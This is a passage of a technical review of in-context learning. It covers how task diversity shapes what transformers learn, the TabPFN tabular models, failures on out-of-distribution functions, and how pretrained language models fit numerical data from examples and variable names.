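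With this design, Raventós and colleagues could calculate two ideal predictors. One is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pool, a weighted average of the $M$ stored vectors. The other is ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal for the normal distribution from which they drew the pool.

The pool's optimal predictor and ridge regression can give very different predictions on a new function. Suppose there is one variable, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and all 16 demonstrations map 1 to 2.5. The pool's optimal predictor estimates a slope of 3.00, because 3 is the closest slope in the pool, while ridge regression estimates 2.46.

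When the training pool held up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the optimal predictor for that pool. It did as well as possible on those functions and poorly on new ones. With larger pools it behaved more like ridge regression, and at around 30,000 functions it matched ridge regression on new functions, even though the optimal predictor for the pool still did much worse on them.

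To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained on more prompts without enlarging the pool. One would expect extra training to bring the model closer to the optimum for its pool, and for small pools it did. Beyond a certain pool size the effect reversed, and more training brought the model closer to ridge regression. They found the threshold at different sizes in different settings:

| Setting | Pool size at the threshold |
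|---|---|
| Main model, 8 variables | between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Smaller model with 4 layers, 8 variables | between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| 16 variables | about 33,000 |
| 32 variables | about 66,000 |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | lower, but with larger errors |
| Small model made deeper or wider | higher |

The threshold only doubled when the number of variables doubled, whereas the number of functions needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially. The threshold is the number of training functions at which further training stops hurting performance. A model may already do well with fewer, which would explain why Garg and colleagues got good results from 10,000 functions of 20 variables, fewer than the table's threshold for 16 variables.

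Above the threshold, the model did not minimize its training loss. The pool's optimal predictor would have had a lower loss, but the model did better on new tasks because it departed from that predictor. Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian, but only in relation to the pool, since ridge regression is Bayesian under the wider prior. When they drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which favors coefficients near zero more strongly, the model approached the optimal predictor for that distribution. It must therefore have learned the general shape of the prior from a finite sample of functions.

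### Why is there a threshold?

Raventós and colleagues suspect that some implicit regularization in training favors the more general solution. They tested a simpler explanation, that a transformer can't store so many vectors precisely, by comparing the transformer with a blurred version of the pool's predictor. Even with the best amount of blur, that predictor did worse on new functions. The threshold also didn't move when they trained the small model four times as long.

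Limits on memory still seem to be part of the answer. The 2026 paper *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* trained models on sequences from a pool of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one. With more than about 256 chains, the model memorized only some of them, and extrapolation suggests that with more than about 5,000, it would memorize none. A separate estimate, based on how memorization time grows with the pool's size, gave a consistent figure. A memory limit also fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that the threshold is higher for larger models.

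Mathematical models now reproduce parts of the transition. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many, and the calculated curves agree closely with simulations. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that more diverse tasks also narrow the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for functions that depend on one linear combination of their inputs. The gap narrows partly because a learner with fixed features does worse on familiar tasks, while a learner that adapts its features mainly improves on new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the shift from memorizing to generalizing in all the settings it tested, including linear regression and a task about drawing balls from urns.

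The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew coefficient vectors from a cap on a sphere and tested the model on vectors from the opposite end. The model succeeded once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its center, regardless of the number of dimensions. A full sphere would be 180 degrees, but in 20 dimensions a cap of 120 degrees already contains about 99 percent of the sphere.

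### Transformers that predict tables

Samuel Müller and colleagues trained transformers on sampled functions before Garg and colleagues did. In 2021, Müller's group introduced the prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on datasets sampled from a chosen prior, such as a Gaussian process or a random neural network. Because training pushes the model towards the Bayes-optimal prediction, a single pass through the network approximates a Bayesian calculation that would otherwise be slow.

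TabPFN applies this idea to tables, for example of patients or loans. Each row with a known answer is a demonstration, its columns are the coordinates of the input, and a row with a missing answer is the query. The developers train the network once on a very large number of synthetic tables. A user then supplies a real table as the prompt and gets predictions without any further training. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 was the first model of this kind to beat tuned boosted trees, for decades the standard method for tables, on standard benchmarks. The size of the tables has grown a thousandfold:

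| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| 3.5 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, which the company released in September 2026. Some of the model's parts resemble the theoretical constructions. For classification, its last step is an attention-weighted average of the known rows' labels, much like the kernel averages described earlier. For numerical answers, it outputs a whole probability distribution. It can process the known rows once and store the result, which then serves as the learned function. After that, each new query takes well under a second.

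The developers have the most freedom in designing the prior. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the synthetic tables to include more columns, more categories per column, and test rows from groups that don't occur among the known rows. In the theory's terms, they redesigned $D_\mathcal{F}$ and $D_\mathcal{X}$ to look more like real data.

The main benchmark is TabArena, which has 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates (*TabPFN-2.5*, 2025). The strongest variant of TabPFN-3.5, which uses extra computation on each table, ranks first of 89 methods there. It wins 96 percent of comparisons with the best conventional method, a tuned MLP, and 57 percent with its closest rival, a version of Google's TabFM. The standard variant is 84 Elo points ahead of TabFM, a win rate of about 62 percent, and takes a tenth of the computing time.

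Results are more mixed on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes very large tables and tables whose query rows come from a later period or a different group, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but tuned combinations of MLPs still lead on large tables and on tables with later periods or new groups. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these combinations even when the period or group differs. Many of the tables with later periods are also large, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from distribution shift and how much from size.

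*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on the diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885) datasets, and lower on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). With 12 of its 24 layers, it did almost as well as the full model on all eight datasets. If the layers carry out an iterative algorithm such as gradient descent, 12 layers must be nearly enough for the algorithm to converge on these tables.

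## Do trained transformers fit functions unlike those they were trained on?

Transformers trained on sampled functions predict well after some changes to their prompts and fail badly after others. The failures matter for the theory because they help show what a model has learned. Least squares uses only the pairs in the prompt, so it fits $9x$ as easily as $x$, regardless of the training functions. Multiplying every output in the prompt by 10 also multiplies its prediction by 10.

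A predictor fitted to its training prompts may not fit functions unlike those it was trained on. Suppose all training functions have the form $ax$ with $a$ between −1 and 1, and the outputs contain slight noise. Given many input-output pairs from $3x$, the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior estimates a slope near 1, the closest the prior allows. For the query $x = 2$, it predicts about 2, while least squares predicts about 6. The two predictors would be almost indistinguishable on long prompts from the training distribution.

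Test prompts can differ from training prompts in the size of the functions, the size or direction of the inputs, or the kind of function. A transformer's accuracy depends heavily on which of these distribution shifts occurs. Garg and colleagues' transformer, for example, stayed accurate when the coefficients doubled but not when the inputs tripled.

### Boundary values

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 transformers on functions of the form $ax + b$. In one experiment they drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ uniformly from −5 to 5, so all training outputs were between −30 and 30. Their largest model followed the function $9x$ until the output reached about 30. For larger inputs its predictions stayed near 30, and on the negative side they stayed near −30. Naim et al. call these limits boundary values. When $9x$ was far beyond them,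 the predictions became erratic.

Neither least squares nor the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training functions would behave this way. Least squares would not stop at 30. The Bayes-optimal predictor would use a slope near 5, because the slope 9 is well outside the training range, and so would predict about 10 at the query 2. The correct answer at that query is 18, and the transformer was roughly right. It had learned a rule that extends to new functions only when the outputs are of a size it saw in training.

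Normally distributed training data has no strict maximum, but the models' outputs were still limited. On the function $10x$, a 12-layer model leveled off at about ±13.7 and a 6-layer model at about ±12. When the coefficients' standard deviation rose from 1 to 10, the 12-layer model's squared error rose from almost zero to 73.5. The error was 64.6 for an 18-layer model and 153 for a single layer with one head. For comparison, always answering zero gives an error of 199, and averaging the outputs of the three nearest demonstrations gives 4.0.

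### Range against precision

An obvious remedy is to train on a wider range. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, drew both the inputs and the coefficients of $ax + b$ from wider and wider ranges during training. They then tested each model on inputs between −1 and 1. These are the squared errors, with the approximate error of always answering zero in the last row:

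| Training range | Test coefficients −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 11 | 44 |

A wider training range made the models more robust but less precise, which Naim, Fouilhé and Asher had described as a dilemma. This trade-off comes partly from the training objective, squared error, which penalizes errors by their absolute size rather than their size relative to the output. A typical error of 47 is small compared with the typical output of about 3,300 in the widest training range, but it is far too large for functions whose outputs never exceed 2.

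The theorems show that a transformer can combine range and precision, although it may need more layers than these models had. In Bai and colleagues' construction for ridge regression, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of range to error. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, making the coefficients ten times as large at the same precision takes about 14 more layers, if we count the constant term as a second input.

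### Polynomials

Naim, Bolte and Asher also trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The prompts had no noise, so ordinary polynomial regression could recover the polynomial exactly from a few demonstrations, at any scale. On functions from the training distribution, all six transformers had errors below 0.001. With coefficients between −10 and 10, the errors ranged from 27 to 38.

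They describe the loss of accuracy as a cliff. For linear functions, the error as a share of the outputs' mean square was 0.002 percent at the training scale, 2 percent at twice that scale, 15 percent at three times and 65 percent at ten times. The error rises a thousandfold between the training scale and twice that scale, but the model's predictions are still quite good at that point, and accuracy declines gradually afterwards. Kernel averaging, the Nadaraya–Watson method, was much less accurate than the transformer at the training scale, with an error of 0.023, but more accurate from three times that scale onwards. At ten times the scale, the error of kernel averaging was 2.75.

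Predictions also became much worse when Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. In a harder task with ten inputs and random neural networks as functions, the model's relative error was 23 percent on prompts like those in training. It rose to 79 percent when the outputs were ten times as large, and to 77 percent when the range of the inputs tripled.

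### What stops the predictions from rising?

The first cause that Naim, Bolte and Asher identify is the readout, the last step of the network. A standard transformer normalizes its final vector, which limits the vector's length, and then converts it to a number with a linear map. With 256 coordinates and default settings, the normalized vector's length is at most 16. If the linear map's weights have length 2 and there is no constant term, no prediction can exceed 32, whatever the prompt contains.

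They prove that a model with such a readout cannot fit any non-constant polynomial on all real inputs. This does not contradict the universality theorem of Furuya and colleagues, which covers only a bounded region and whose proof leaves out normalization.

The bound explains the ceiling, but removing it didn't make the model accurate on unfamiliar functions. A model trained without the final normalization was just as accurate as the standard model on familiar functions, but with coefficients between −10 and 10 its error reached 36, compared with 27 for the standard model. Its predictions also didn't scale in proportion when Naim, Bolte and Asher multiplied all the outputs in a prompt by the same number. The model had therefore not learned least squares, even without the normalization.

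Their second suspected cause is attention. In a simplified layer without position information, the score between the query $x$ and a context token $x_j$ is proportional to $x x_j$, and the query's score with itself is proportional to $x^2$. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a query of 10 has a score of 10 with a context token of 1 and a score of 100 with itself. After the softmax, the context token gets almost no weight. If the constant is negative, nearly all the attention goes to the most extreme token instead.

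Naim, Bolte and Asher measured this in a trained model using the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, where the $a_j$ are the attention weights. It equals the number of tokens if attention is uniform and 1 if a single token gets all of it. In the first layer, it fell to about 1.8 when the queries' range was nine times that of training. Very far from the training range, predictions settled at fixed values that depended little on the examples. These values are not always the extreme training outputs. One model trained on outputs between −2 and 2 predicted about −0.39 for very large positive queries and 0.15 for very large negative ones.

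However, flattening the attention didn't help, either in a finished model or throughout training. A model with linear attention, which has no softmax, had an error of 30 with coefficients between −10 and 10. A network with neither attention nor final normalization, which averages encoded demonstrations, had an error of 42. These results make it unlikely that the two mechanisms are the main cause, though both may increase the error. A simpler explanation is that training rewards accurate predictions only within the training range and doesn't constrain predictions outside it.

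The failure with linear attention is consistent with the theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, whose trained layer tolerates changes in the coefficients, because the two results concern different networks. Their single layer multiplies the demonstrations' outputs by weights that depend only on the inputs, so larger outputs give proportionally larger predictions. A twelve-layer network with MLPs and normalization doesn't have this property.

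Naim, Bolte and Asher tried many other remedies, including longer training, nonlinear input and output maps, and different sequences of polynomial degrees. Rescaling each prompt's outputs to a standard size helped far from the training range but raised the error on familiar linear functions to 0.10.

The remedy that worked was to build the algorithm into the network. In this hybrid, a transformer sees only the inputs and computes 16 features for each, and an exact ridge regression then fits the outputs. The squared error was 0.0007 at the training scale and 0.08 at ten times that scale. Scaling everything by ten multiplies squared error by 100, so the relative accuracy barely changed. But on familiar functions the hybrid's error was about 80 times that of the ordinary transformer, and its designer has to know in advance that ridge regression suits the task.

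### Is it least squares even on familiar prompts?

Transformers trained on linear functions fit them much less precisely than least squares does. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (2024) that their squared error leveled off at about $10^{-5}$, even when the demonstrations determined the function completely. Gradient descent was nine orders of magnitude more precise. The models even had trouble learning to multiply lists of numbers entry by entry.

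Low precision alone is weak evidence that a transformer hasn't learned an algorithm, since a network that ran gradient descent with small errors in each layer would also level off in accuracy. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible obstacles to high precision. The architecture may be unable to express a precise algorithm, or training may fail to find one.

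Transformers can learn to compute least squares in at least one special case. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear attention network that computes the exact least-squares formula for a simple regression task. A transformer trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights learned this solution. But it was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, so this doesn't show that ordinary training on function values leads to the same result.

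### Directions that never occurred in training

One way to test a model is to change the direction of the inputs or coefficients without making them larger. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables with 40 demonstrations. The training inputs all lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the model on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 perpendicular directions, and from the full space. Least squares works on all three, given enough demonstrations, but the transformer worked only on prompts like those in training. Restricting the coefficients instead of the inputs gave similar results.

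The two versions of the experiment support different conclusions. If the training coefficients lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, a model that uses this fact needs only 10 demonstrations to determine the function, while least squares needs 20. Training therefore favors a predictor that ignores the other directions, and the Bayesian account predicts that it will fail on coefficients outside the subspace.

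When training inputs are restricted to a subspace, least squares would do as well as any method on the training prompts, but so would least squares preceded by a step that deletes the unused directions. Nothing in training distinguishes the two. If a linear map turns inputs into token vectors, as is common in these experiments, the gradient never changes how that map treats the unused directions, so their weights keep their random initial values. The failure shows that the model is not a general least-squares solver, but the model may still run a similar algorithm within the training subspace.

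Hill and colleagues also found that on familiar prompts, the network's internal vectors tended to vary along the same two main directions from prompt to prompt, while on unfamiliar ones these directions were unstable. A measure of this pattern correlated strongly with low error, so it might help detect prompts on which a model is unreliable.

### How the error grows with the angle

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, derive the error for a single layer of linear attention. The training coefficients lie in one $r$-dimensional subspace, and the test coefficients lie in another at an angle $\theta$ to it. With very long prompts, the risk is

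$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The trained layer takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the training subspace, so it loses the part of the coefficients that lies outside. For $r = 5$ without noise, the risk is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, which is no better than always answering zero. A GPT-2 model with six layers had the same errors once it had enough demonstrations.

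The result changes if half the training functions come from one subspace and half from a second, perpendicular one. Kwon and colleagues prove that the layer then also learns functions that lie between the two subspaces, although none of the training functions lie there. With $r = 5$ and no noise, the theorem requires more than 99 demonstrations in the training prompts, and at least as many in the test prompts, to get the risk below 0.5. GPT-2 again behaved the same way.

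The linear layer generalizes here partly because it is so limited. Its best weights depend on the training functions only through the average of $ww^\top$, where $w$ is the coefficient vector. This average is the same for two perpendicular subspaces as for a normal distribution over all their combinations, so the layer can't exploit the absence of combinations in training. A more powerful model could, so the GPT-2 result is more surprising than the linear layer's.

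### When a model extends to the whole sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues found much better generalization in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, where the 120-degree threshold was for coefficient vectors of length one drawn from a spherical cap. Each prompt had 50 examples with ten input variables. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, but it rose to about 135 degrees when the researchers added noise with variance 0.25. It was also about 135 degrees for a yes-or-no classification task. When the functions to be learned were small neural networks, the threshold was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers sampled those networks' weights.

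A Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap could not do this. For a test vector 175 degrees from the center, the closest vector in a 120-degree cap is still 55 degrees away. Predicting with that vector gives an error of about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The transformer's error was far lower, so it was not simply applying its training prior. Models trained on narrow caps relied more on the prior, and with few demonstrations they beat least squares on functions from their training distribution.

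This success is consistent with the boundary values. When the inputs are standard normal and the coefficient vector has length one, the outputs have the same distribution whatever the vector's direction, so the test never requires unusually large predictions. Goddard and colleagues also report that models trained on caps of at least 45 degrees worked for vectors shorter than one, which produce smaller outputs than those in training. The results of Naim and colleagues concern outputs that grow.

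Hill and colleagues' result doesn't really conflict with this one either. They removed ten directions completely, whereas a 120-degree cap contains functions with sizable components in every direction.

Contrary to what Kwon and colleagues suggest, in-context learning does not always generalize to linear combinations of the training functions, at least for prompts of 50 examples. Models trained on a 15-degree cap in ten dimensions failed on distant directions, even though the cap contains ten independent vectors, whose combinations fill the whole space. Within the cap, a vector's squared components perpendicular to the center add up to at most 0.067, spread over nine directions, so training does little to improve the model's estimates of them.

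### Sums of familiar functions

The clearest disagreement concerns sums. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained one GPT-2 model on multiples of $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$, with only one of these functions in each prompt. For a second model they replaced $\sin 3x$ with weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. Both models were accurate on the single functions. These are the squared errors on sums after 31 to 40 examples:

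| Test function | Single functions only | One kind of sum in training |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ (the sum in training) | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| $\cos x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.0053 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

The first model's error averaged 0.051 across the six kinds of sum that neither model had trained on, and the second's averaged 0.0017. Including a single kind of sum in training made the model much better at the others.

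Their experiments with products are harder to interpret. Since $\sin x \cos x = \tfrac12 \sin 2x$, the product of these two functions belongs to a class the first model was trained on. Yet the model's error was 0.027 on such products and 0.00002 on multiples of $\sin 2x$. Perhaps the products' coefficients came from a different range. Compositions, in which one function takes another's output as its input, were even harder to fit. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 also learned new compositions in context only if its fine-tuning data had included some compositions.

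Kwon and colleagues ran almost the same test with sums and got the opposite result. They trained GPT-2 on multiples of $\cos \pi x$, $\cos 2\pi x$ and $\cos 3\pi x$, one at a time, and report negligible error on all mixtures of the three. They found the same pattern with three Hermite polynomials. But Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a model on functions that were either a constant $a$ or a multiple $bx$, and their result agrees with Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Its error on $a + bx$ was 0.11, about a quarter of the error from always answering zero. Training on many fixed mixtures of the two reduced the model's error to 0.01.

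These studies change the functions in the same way, so their results do conflict. Prompt length may explain some of the disagreement, since Kwon and colleagues used 150 examples and the two studies that found failures used about 40. But in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the first model's average error on sums fell only from 0.067 after 11 to 20 examples to 0.049 after 31 to 40, so it isn't clear that longer prompts alone would remove the disagreement. The studies also used different architectures and input ranges.

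Li and colleagues' theorem on function classes implies that a transformer that handles such sums exists. The theorem's constant $C_{\mathcal F}$ depends on the largest strength of any function in the class at each frequency. A weighted average of functions in the class never exceeds that strength, so adding all such averages to the class leaves $C_{\mathcal F}$ unchanged and increases only the covering number. The features that work for the single functions can therefore work for their averages too, if there are enough features. Whether training finds such a transformer seems to depend on details of the training prompts that the theorem does not cover.

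## Do pretrained language models fit numerical functions from examples?

Language models trained on text can fit simple numerical functions from examples in a prompt, sometimes almost as well as standard statistical methods. They can also reach the right answer by recognizing what the numbers measure and using what they learned about that subject in pretraining, a method the theory leaves out.

### Number pairs as text

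Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models 50 demonstrations as plain text and asked for the output at a new input. In one test the outputs were a linear function of three variables, only one of which mattered. These are the average absolute errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
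| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The data contained no noise, but the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals. With coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 100, rounding alone causes an average error of about 0.125, so Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, was nearly as accurate as the data allowed. Beating gradient boosting and random forests on this task is a modest achievement, because both combine decision trees, which predict in steps and need many steps to approximate a straight line.

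The models also did well on several curved functions but struggled with functions computed by random neural networks. Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on functions of this kind, could learn them. The difference fits the Bayesian account, since ordinary text rarely contains the outputs of random networks.

### Functions drawn from a known prior

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues tested Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models, on functions drawn from priors they had chosen. They used the versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, reduced to 4 bits per weight.

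The priors were Gaussian processes, whose kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, while the Matérn-½ kernel produces jagged ones that have no slope at any point. Each kernel has a length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs are nearly unrelated. Akata and colleagues used length scales of 1 and 8 for inputs between 0 and 29. They drew 200 functions for each combination of kernel and length scale, in one, two, three and four dimensions. A prompt contained up to 49 noisy demonstrations and an instruction to reply with only a number.

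Because the researchers knew the prior, they could compare the models with Gaussian-process regression, which is Bayes-optimal if it uses the right kernel. They also compared them with the nearest-neighbour rule. The Qwen models had lower errors than nearest neighbour and generally approached Gaussian-process regression as the number of demonstrations grew. The 14-billion-parameter model was noticeably more accurate than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. Errors in four dimensions were about the same as in one.

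For functions with a short length scale, the models' error after a few demonstrations was lower than that of Gaussian-process regression. No predictor can beat Gaussian-process regression with the right prior on average over that prior, so either the 200 functions happened to favor the models or the regression's prior wasn't exactly right.

The stated settings also make the comparison with nearest neighbour easy to win. The functions' values have a variance of 0.001, and so does the noise. The nearest-neighbour rule copies one noisy output, and the test scores it against another, so its expected error is at least 0.036. Always answering zero gives the same error. Even a learner that knew the function exactly would have an error of 0.025, because of the noise in the test outputs. Coming close to Gaussian-process regression is therefore the more meaningful result. (A remark elsewhere in the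 paper implies that the outputs range over about 1, and with functions that large, beating nearest neighbour would be harder.)

Other model families did worse. Among Meta's Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights beat nearest neighbour, and only occasionally. The smallest Llama, with 3 billion weights, made errors far larger than the outputs themselves. Google's Gemma 3 models did better than the Llamas, and two Mistral models did very poorly. Evidently, not every language model of a given size can fit functions from number pairs.

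### Do the models expect rough functions?

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' prior from their answers. Given the same demonstrations, a Gaussian process produces a probability distribution for the output at the query. The researchers computed this distribution for several kernels and recorded the logarithm of its density at the model's answer, called the log-likelihood. The kernel with the highest average log-likelihood should resemble the model's prior.

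For one-dimensional functions, the Matérn-½ kernel, which describes jagged functions, ranked highest for all three Qwen models, and the squared exponential kernel, which describes smooth ones, ranked lowest. This held even when the functions in the prompt were smooth. Taken at face value, the result means the models are biased toward rough functions, whereas experiments with people suggest that people expect smooth ones.

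But the test favors rough kernels for another reason. A rough function is hard to predict between the demonstrations, so a rough kernel gives a wide distribution that tolerates inaccurate answers. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel both predict 0 at the query, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and the model answers 0.3:

| | Smooth kernel | Rough kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the answer | −3.1 | −0.4 |
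| The same after adding a variance of 0.09 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The rough kernel wins in the first row although both kernels make the same prediction.

Akata and colleagues found this problem themselves when they applied the test to Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. The test favored the jagged kernel even when a process with the smooth kernel had made the predictions. They corrected for this by treating each answer as a noisy version of a Gaussian process's prediction, with an extra variance estimated from all answers and kernels together. The second row of the table shows how such a correction can reverse the ranking.

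After the correction, the models' answers were more likely under the smoother kernels in some cases, depending on the functions in the prompt. Among squared exponential kernels, the answers were still more likely under short length scales. This suggests that the models expect outputs to change over short distances, but the evidence is not strong, because a short length scale also widens the distribution, and an incomplete correction would leave the same bias in place. The results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the models have "a consistent tendency toward rougher functions".

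The ranking changed with more input dimensions. A kernel of intermediate smoothness ranked highest in two dimensions, and the squared exponential ranked highest in three and four. Akata and colleagues interpret this as a prior that shifts towards smooth functions in higher dimensions. The comparison appears to use the uncorrected likelihoods, so the widths of the distributions may again explain part of the change.

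### What fine-tuning changes

The same researchers then fine-tuned the models on smooth functions, using the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8. They trained only a small set of added weights and compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct output's tokens. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model produce several answers and rewards those with smaller errors. On new smooth functions, both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's error closer to that of Gaussian-process regression, whatever the number of demonstrations.

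To see how the training changed the models' expectations, the researchers again computed average log-likelihoods under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8. These are the values after 2,000 training steps:

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
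| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the likelihood on jagged functions, while reinforcement learning raised it on both kinds. Akata and colleagues see this as a sign that the supervised models memorized their training data and the models trained with reinforcement learning learned something more general.

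Training could raise these averages simply by making wild answers rarer, because averages this low come from answers far outside the range that is plausible under the Gaussian process. The researchers suggest this explanation for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, whose answers became more likely under every kernel. On jagged functions, a higher likelihood under the smooth kernel is also not an improvement in itself, since the best predictor would use the jagged kernel. The lower errors are better evidence that fine-tuning works than the higher likelihoods are.

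### Learning or recall?

In these tests, the model isn't told what the numbers represent. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, instead used real data on Indian applicants' chances of admission to graduate programs, medical insurance costs in the United States, and the prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with 10, 30 or 100 examples, using three versions of the prompt. One version kept the variable names, such as "Mileage". Another replaced them with labels such as "Feature 1". The third kept the names but replaced the outputs with random numbers.

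With 10 examples, the names improved predictions considerably, and the models did better than ridge regression and random forests. With 100 examples, all these methods were about equally accurate, with or without names. Examples with random outputs led to the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions even worse, so the models must have been learning from the outputs. Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between learning from the examples and retrieving knowledge.

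The order of the examples also mattered. Sorting them by output lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger with 100 examples than with 10. Ascending order pushed the predictions up and descending order pushed them down. The theory that represents a context as a distribution rules out any effect of order.

Nafar and colleagues doubt that removing the names is enough to prevent recall. On the insurance and car data, extra variables improved the language models' predictions even when they carried little information, which suggests that the models had seen the numbers in training. Nafar and colleagues also object that the functions in Vacareanu and colleagues' tests are too close to familiar formulas. Their example of a line with waves added, which they treat as nearly the same as the line, isn't convincing. The waves move the function by up to 13 units from a line that rises to 100, and several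 language models outranked linear regression on this function, so they must have followed the waves as well.

### What variable names add

A much larger comparison appeared in November 2026. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested one model from each of five developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). The 20 datasets came from nine fields, such as structural engineering and biomedicine. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always answering the average and negative for anything worse. These are the medians, with the three best dedicated methods in the last column:

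| Examples | Models with names | Models without names | Dedicated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | n/a |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.081 |
| 100 | 0.865 | about 0.825 | 0.846 |

With five examples and no names, the language models did no better than a constant guess. Names alone weren't enough either, but names and examples together worked far better than the dedicated methods. With 100 examples, the names added only 0.04.

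The column without names is the closest to the theory, in which a function has only inputs and outputs. In that column, the language models did about as well as the dedicated methods with 5 or 10 examples, but worse than TabPFN with 25 or more. TabPFN-3, the version tested, is far smaller than the language models, but its developers built it specifically for this task.

Memorization probably doesn't explain the models' accuracy, since the models did about as well on six datasets released after their training data ended. All five models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so newer models may do better. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the somewhat newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it is about basic number handling, such as comparing and rounding, rather than fitting functions.

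To find out why names help, Ma, Chen and colleagues varied prompts that contained five examples. Correct names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.343. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field reduced accuracy slightly. When the researchers kept the correct names but multiplied or divided each column by a hidden factor between 5 and about 32, the gain was still 0.234. So the model uses the names mostly to infer how each variable affects the result, and less to infer how large the numbers should be.

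In the theory's terms, a variable's name changes the prior $D_\mathcal{F}$. The name "mileage" makes decreasing functions more likely before the model has seen any prices. This helps in practice, but it makes language models hard to compare with the theorems, because the best prediction can differ between two prompts with identical numbers.

### When the names contradict the examples

On real data the names and the examples usually agree, so it is hard to tell which of them a prediction relies on. Ma, Chen and colleagues therefore designed 25 tasks in which only the names could settle the answer. One is about how far a loaded beam bends, which is proportional to

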